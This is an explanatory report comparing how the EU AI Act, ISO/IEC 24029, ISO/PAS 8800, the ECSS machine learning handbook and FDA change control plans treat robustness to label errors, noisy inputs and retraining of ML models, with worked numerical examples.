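The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act applies across industries. It turns some ethical principles into binding requirements for high-risk AI systems, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, and AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

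Article 10's central requirement, quoted in Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* (2025), is that training, validation and test sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Recital 67, an explanatory passage reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes clear that this includes the labels. The European Commission's online summary, on its *Article 10* page, leaves out "to the best extent possible" and describes the data as "free of errors". The summary has no legal force, and the omitted words matter because nobody can label a large data set perfectly.

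Article 10 sets a standard for the data but doesn't address how much the remaining errors affect the model. In the four-point example, a misplaced decimal point did far more harm at the last data point than at the first, although in both cases one label in four was wrong. A company with limited time for checking labels would do well to estimate first how much each one influences the model, although the article doesn't require it.

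Article 15 covers robustness and cybersecurity. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. That covers a noisy sensor and a flipped bit in memory. A separate paragraph on attacks names data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components, and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Together the two articles cover accidental and deliberate perturbations as follows:

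| | Accidental | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Article 10(3) | Article 15(5), data poisoning |
| Pretrained components | No specific provision in these articles | Article 15(5), model poisoning |
| Inputs in operation | Article 15(4) | Article 15(5), adversarial examples |

Article 15(4) also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, feedback loops in which a system's outputs can corrupt its future training data. Suppose a program detects 92% of collapsed lungs on X-rays, and the hospital's doctors record a lung as healthy whenever the program does. Then 8% of the collapsed lungs will be labeled healthy in the next training set, and the retrained program will learn to miss similar cases.

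Neither article specifies a test or a threshold. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 15(1) requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle. A provider who retrains regularly could use evidence that the learning algorithm is stable to help show this, but could instead test each new model.

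The details should come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing in a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The standards are late, and the law firm CMS lists delayed standards and guidance among the reasons the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026.

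Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations, according to the National Law Review. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the 2028 date applies to products in section A of the AI Act's Annex I.

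Section B of that annex covers cars and aircraft, so Articles 10 and 15 do not apply to them directly. Instead, the EU has to take the requirements in those articles into account when it writes rules for those sectors, which is why EASA proposed its own specifications on AI trustworthiness.

### ISO/IEC 24029

The international standards on neural network robustness are more specific about methods, but they mostly cover finished networks and their inputs. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a technical report that gives background and sets no requirements. It groups methods for assessing robustness into statistical tests, formal proofs and empirical methods such as field trials. Its definition of robustness is broad enough to include hardware failure, though most of the text is about inputs.

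Part 2, on formal methods, describes four properties. The examples in the table concern a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera.

| Property | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | How far the output stays the same when inputs change | Does the estimated distance from the centre line stay the same if the image gets noisier? |
| Sensitivity | How far the output varies when inputs change | Does the estimate change if the aircraft moves a metre to the left? |
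| Relevance | How the inputs rank by their effect on the output | Do the runway markings affect the estimate more than the clouds do? |
| Reachability | Whether the system can get into a given set of states | Can the aircraft leave the runway? |

Stability alone is not enough. A network that always returns the same number passes any stability test but fails a sensitivity test, because its output does not change with the aircraft's position.

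Under Part 2, developers can test stability by fixing the size of the perturbation and checking whether the output stays within a threshold, or by looking for the largest region in which it does. For the fitted line f(x) = 1.99x and a threshold of 0.2, the largest input error that keeps the output within the threshold is 0.1005. ISO/IEC advise against using stability as a criterion for chaotic systems, where small changes in the input should lead to large changes in the output.

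The terms are used less consistently than the table suggests. A note in Part 2 describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when input changes are informative. This contradicts the definition above it, and the 2022 draft had the opposite wording, so the note is probably an editing mistake. In the draft of Part 3, on statistical methods, stability means an unchanged output, while sensitivity includes the ability to keep outputs within a certain neighbourhood. Under these definitions, the fitted line is never stable, because every change to x changes the output. EASA's formula for model stability then describes what Part 3 calls sensitivity. A developer who reports to several authorities should therefore state the formula and the tolerances along with the name of the property.

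The draft of Part 3 also requires developers running an assessment to specify the perturbations, justify a threshold in advance, test each perturbation separately where possible, and then test meaningful combinations. They should check again after deployment if the arithmetic has changed. ISO/IEC also call for further checks during operation, more often for riskier uses.

One proposed criterion is the drop in performance between expected and unexpected conditions. Used alone, it can favour the worse model. With a limit of two percentage points, a detector that finds 60% of obstacles in clear weather and 59% in fog passes, while one that finds 98% and 95% fails. Developers also need a minimum performance level for each condition.

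None of the three parts contains a requirement on the stability of learning algorithms, but the draft of Part 3 comes close in its clause on selecting data sets. In its examples, developers retrain a network on bootstrap samples, on different folds of the data, or with one point left out at a time. ISO/IEC treat large variation in the results as a sign that the model is not robust, although these methods change the training data rather than the inputs.

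The leave-one-out example is a flawed stability test because it scores each retrained model on the point left out of its training data, so every model is tested on a different point. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns y = 2x is perfectly stable, but its errors on the four left-out points are 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2. With a classifier that is 95% accurate, 5% of the runs score zero and the rest score one, even if retraining changes no predictions. Testing all the retrained models on the same separate inputs would fix this. The bootstrap example compares only performance metrics, so it can miss churn in individual predictions.

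BSI (2026), the British standards body, issued the draft of ISO/IEC 24029 Part 3 for comment on 2 February. By 28 April the draft had reached stage 40.60, meaning voting had closed. Each part of the standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. Developing Part 2 jointly with JTC 21 did not make it a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

### Road vehicles

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in December 2024. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, before it has agreed on a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, which concerns faults in a vehicle's electronics, and on ISO 21448, which concerns hazards that arise without a fault, such as when a camera system doesn't recognise a pedestrian.

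ISO/PAS 8800 covers both training data and behaviour in operation. Clause 11 covers the data sets, and clause 12 covers the verification and validation of the AI system. Manufacturers present their evidence in an assurance argument, which links each safety claim to tests and analyses.

A retraining experiment would fit well into such an argument. If a manufacturer's labels miss about as many clear objects as the labels for the KITTI street images did (2.4% of the original labels), its engineers could delete another 2.4% of the labels, retrain with several seeds, and measure how many more pedestrians the detector misses. A sharp increase would be a reason to improve the labels before relying on the detector. The deletions should follow the pattern of the annotators' real omissions rather than being random.

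The specification is voluntary, though a carmaker can write it into contracts with suppliers.

### Spacecraft

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), in which the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry take part, published a *Machine learning handbook* for European space projects in 2024. It offers guidance for all software except category A, the most critical. For labelling, it recommends involving experts in the field, giving annotators precise rules, standardising the procedure and checking labels from volunteers. It also counts time stamps and similar metadata as part of the data, so a wrong time stamp is a data error.

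ECSS acknowledges that training can give a different result each time, even with the same data and process, but it doesn't recommend measuring how much the results differ. It defines variance as the variation of a given model across subsets of data. Read literally, this means testing one model on several subsets, which would reveal weak spots in that model but not what retraining would change.

For the finished model, ECSS distinguishes local robustness (responding equivalently to similar inputs) from global robustness (working despite abnormal or unknown inputs). These correspond roughly to EASA's model stability and model robustness, respectively. ISO/IEC use "global" differently, for a property that holds over all possible inputs.

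The ECSS handbook recommends testing models with corner cases, inputs from outside the training distribution, adversarial inputs and flipped bits in the parameters. It recommends repeating the tests after quantisation or pruning. It also suggests adding realistic noise to the training data, including the extra noise from an ageing sensor. The handbook lists poisoning as a type of attack, but its description of adversarial testing covers only altered inputs.

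ECSS recommends caution with formal methods and places more weight on a "safety cage", conventional software or hardware that intervenes before a bad output can cause harm. In its example, a model estimates a lunar lander's height to determine when to fire the engines. Firing too late could destroy the lander, while firing too early may only waste fuel. A simpler, less precise algorithm therefore estimates the height in parallel, and further rules determine which estimate to use when the two disagree.

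A safety cage can catch a bad output whether the cause was a wrong label, a noisy sensor or a flipped bit. The number of bad outputs it catches depends on the check it uses. In the four-point example, the model trained on 0.78 instead of 7.8 returns 3.16 at x = 3, where it should return about 6. A range check from 0 to 10 would accept this output, but a check that the output is within 1 of the rough rule y = 2x would reject it.

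The handbook's failure analysis starts from the finished model. ECSS assumes that no safety-relevant aspects need to be considered during training and treats the model as the smallest unit of software, so a mislabelled training set appears in the analysis only as an incorrect output. This approach is reasonable if the safety cage works independently of the model, but it gives engineers little help in finding the cause of the error.

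### Medical devices that change after approval

A manufacturer normally needs a new review from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to an approved medical device. Software that is retrained on new data could therefore need a review each time. In 2022 Congress explicitly allowed the FDA, under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, to authorise a predetermined change control plan. By authorising the plan, the FDA approves certain future changes in advance.

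In guidance for AI-enabled software, finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- a modification protocol, which explains how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain, evaluate and release the new model;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan limits what the manufacturer may change without a new submission, and the device must keep its intended use. The plan covers changes to the training data in its retraining procedure, and disturbed inputs in whatever tests its evaluation includes.

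Unlike the frozen models in EASA's current guidance, these models are meant to have successors, so it matters directly what the algorithm does with new data. One of the FDA's examples is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer may want to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. Suppose the plan requires the software to detect at least 90% of emergencies, and the manufacturer tests both versions on 1,000 recorded ones. These figures are invented:

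| | New model raises alarm | New model stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Old model raised alarm | 870 | 50 |
| Old model stayed silent | 60 | 20 |

The old model detected 920 emergencies and the new one detects 930, so both meet the requirement. But the result has changed for 110 patients, and the new model misses 50 emergencies that the old one caught. Those 50 might share a rare condition, or the nurses might have learned to rely on the software for such cases. The overall gain isn't clear evidence of improvement either, because a difference of ten or more in either direction would occur about 39% of the time if the two models were equally good.

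A plan could therefore limit new errors as well as overall performance, for example by allowing the new model to miss no more than 2% of the emergencies that its predecessor caught. In this case the limit would be 18 emergencies, and the manufacturer could not release the new model because it exceeds that limit. Averaging several models trained with different seeds would probably reduce the number of new errors.

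The stability of the learning algorithm also affects how often retraining produces a model that meets the requirement. Suppose models must detect at least 90% of emergencies, and retrained models detect 91% on average, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the rates follow a normal distribution, about 16% of the models fall below 90%. With a standard deviation of half a point, about 2% do.

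A manufacturer with an unstable algorithm may be tempted to retrain until a model passes. A model that truly detects 89% of emergencies has about a 17% chance of detecting at least 900 of 1,000 test cases. If the manufacturer tries ten such models, each on a fresh test set, the chance that at least one passes is about 84%. Reusing one test set doesn't solve the problem, because repeated use makes its results unreliable. The plan should limit the number of attempts and require a separate final test.

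It should also require comparing every new model with both the previous one and the originally authorised one. Otherwise, if each update may be one percentage point worse than the one before, five updates can lower performance by five points without breaking the rule.

The AI Act has a similar but narrower provision. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. If the system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

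### The regimes compared

| Regime | Training data | Inputs in operation | Deployed model | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | LM-11: analysis of learning-algorithm stability | LM-12, LM-13, IMP-09, IMP-10: verification | IMP-06: check that properties survive conversion | Guidance; EASA has made an earlier issue binding through a special condition |
| EU AI Act | Article 10(3): data quality; Article 15(5): poisoning | Article 15(4): errors; Article 15(5): adversarial examples | Article 15(4): faults within the system | Binding for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028; not directly for cars and aircraft |
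| ISO/IEC 24029-1 | No requirement | Overview of methods | Mentions tests with quantised weights | Technical report, no requirements |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | No requirement on stability under retraining | Clause 5: four properties | Clause 7.4: deployment | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Clause 8: retraining, as examples only | Clauses 6 to 8: statistical tests | Clause 5: effect of changed arithmetic | Draft of a voluntary standard |
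| ISO/PAS 8800 | Clause 11: data sets | Clause 12: verification and validation | Hardware faults are within its scope | Voluntary specification |
| ECSS handbook | Section 6.4.1: data and label quality | Section 6.4.3: noise, unusual and adversarial inputs | Section 6.4.3: bit flips, tests after optimisation | Guidance, not for category A software |
| FDA change control plans | Modification protocol: data management and retraining | Modification protocol: performance evaluation | Modification protocol: update procedures | Statute (section 515C) and non-binding guidance; an authorised plan limits changes made without a new submission |
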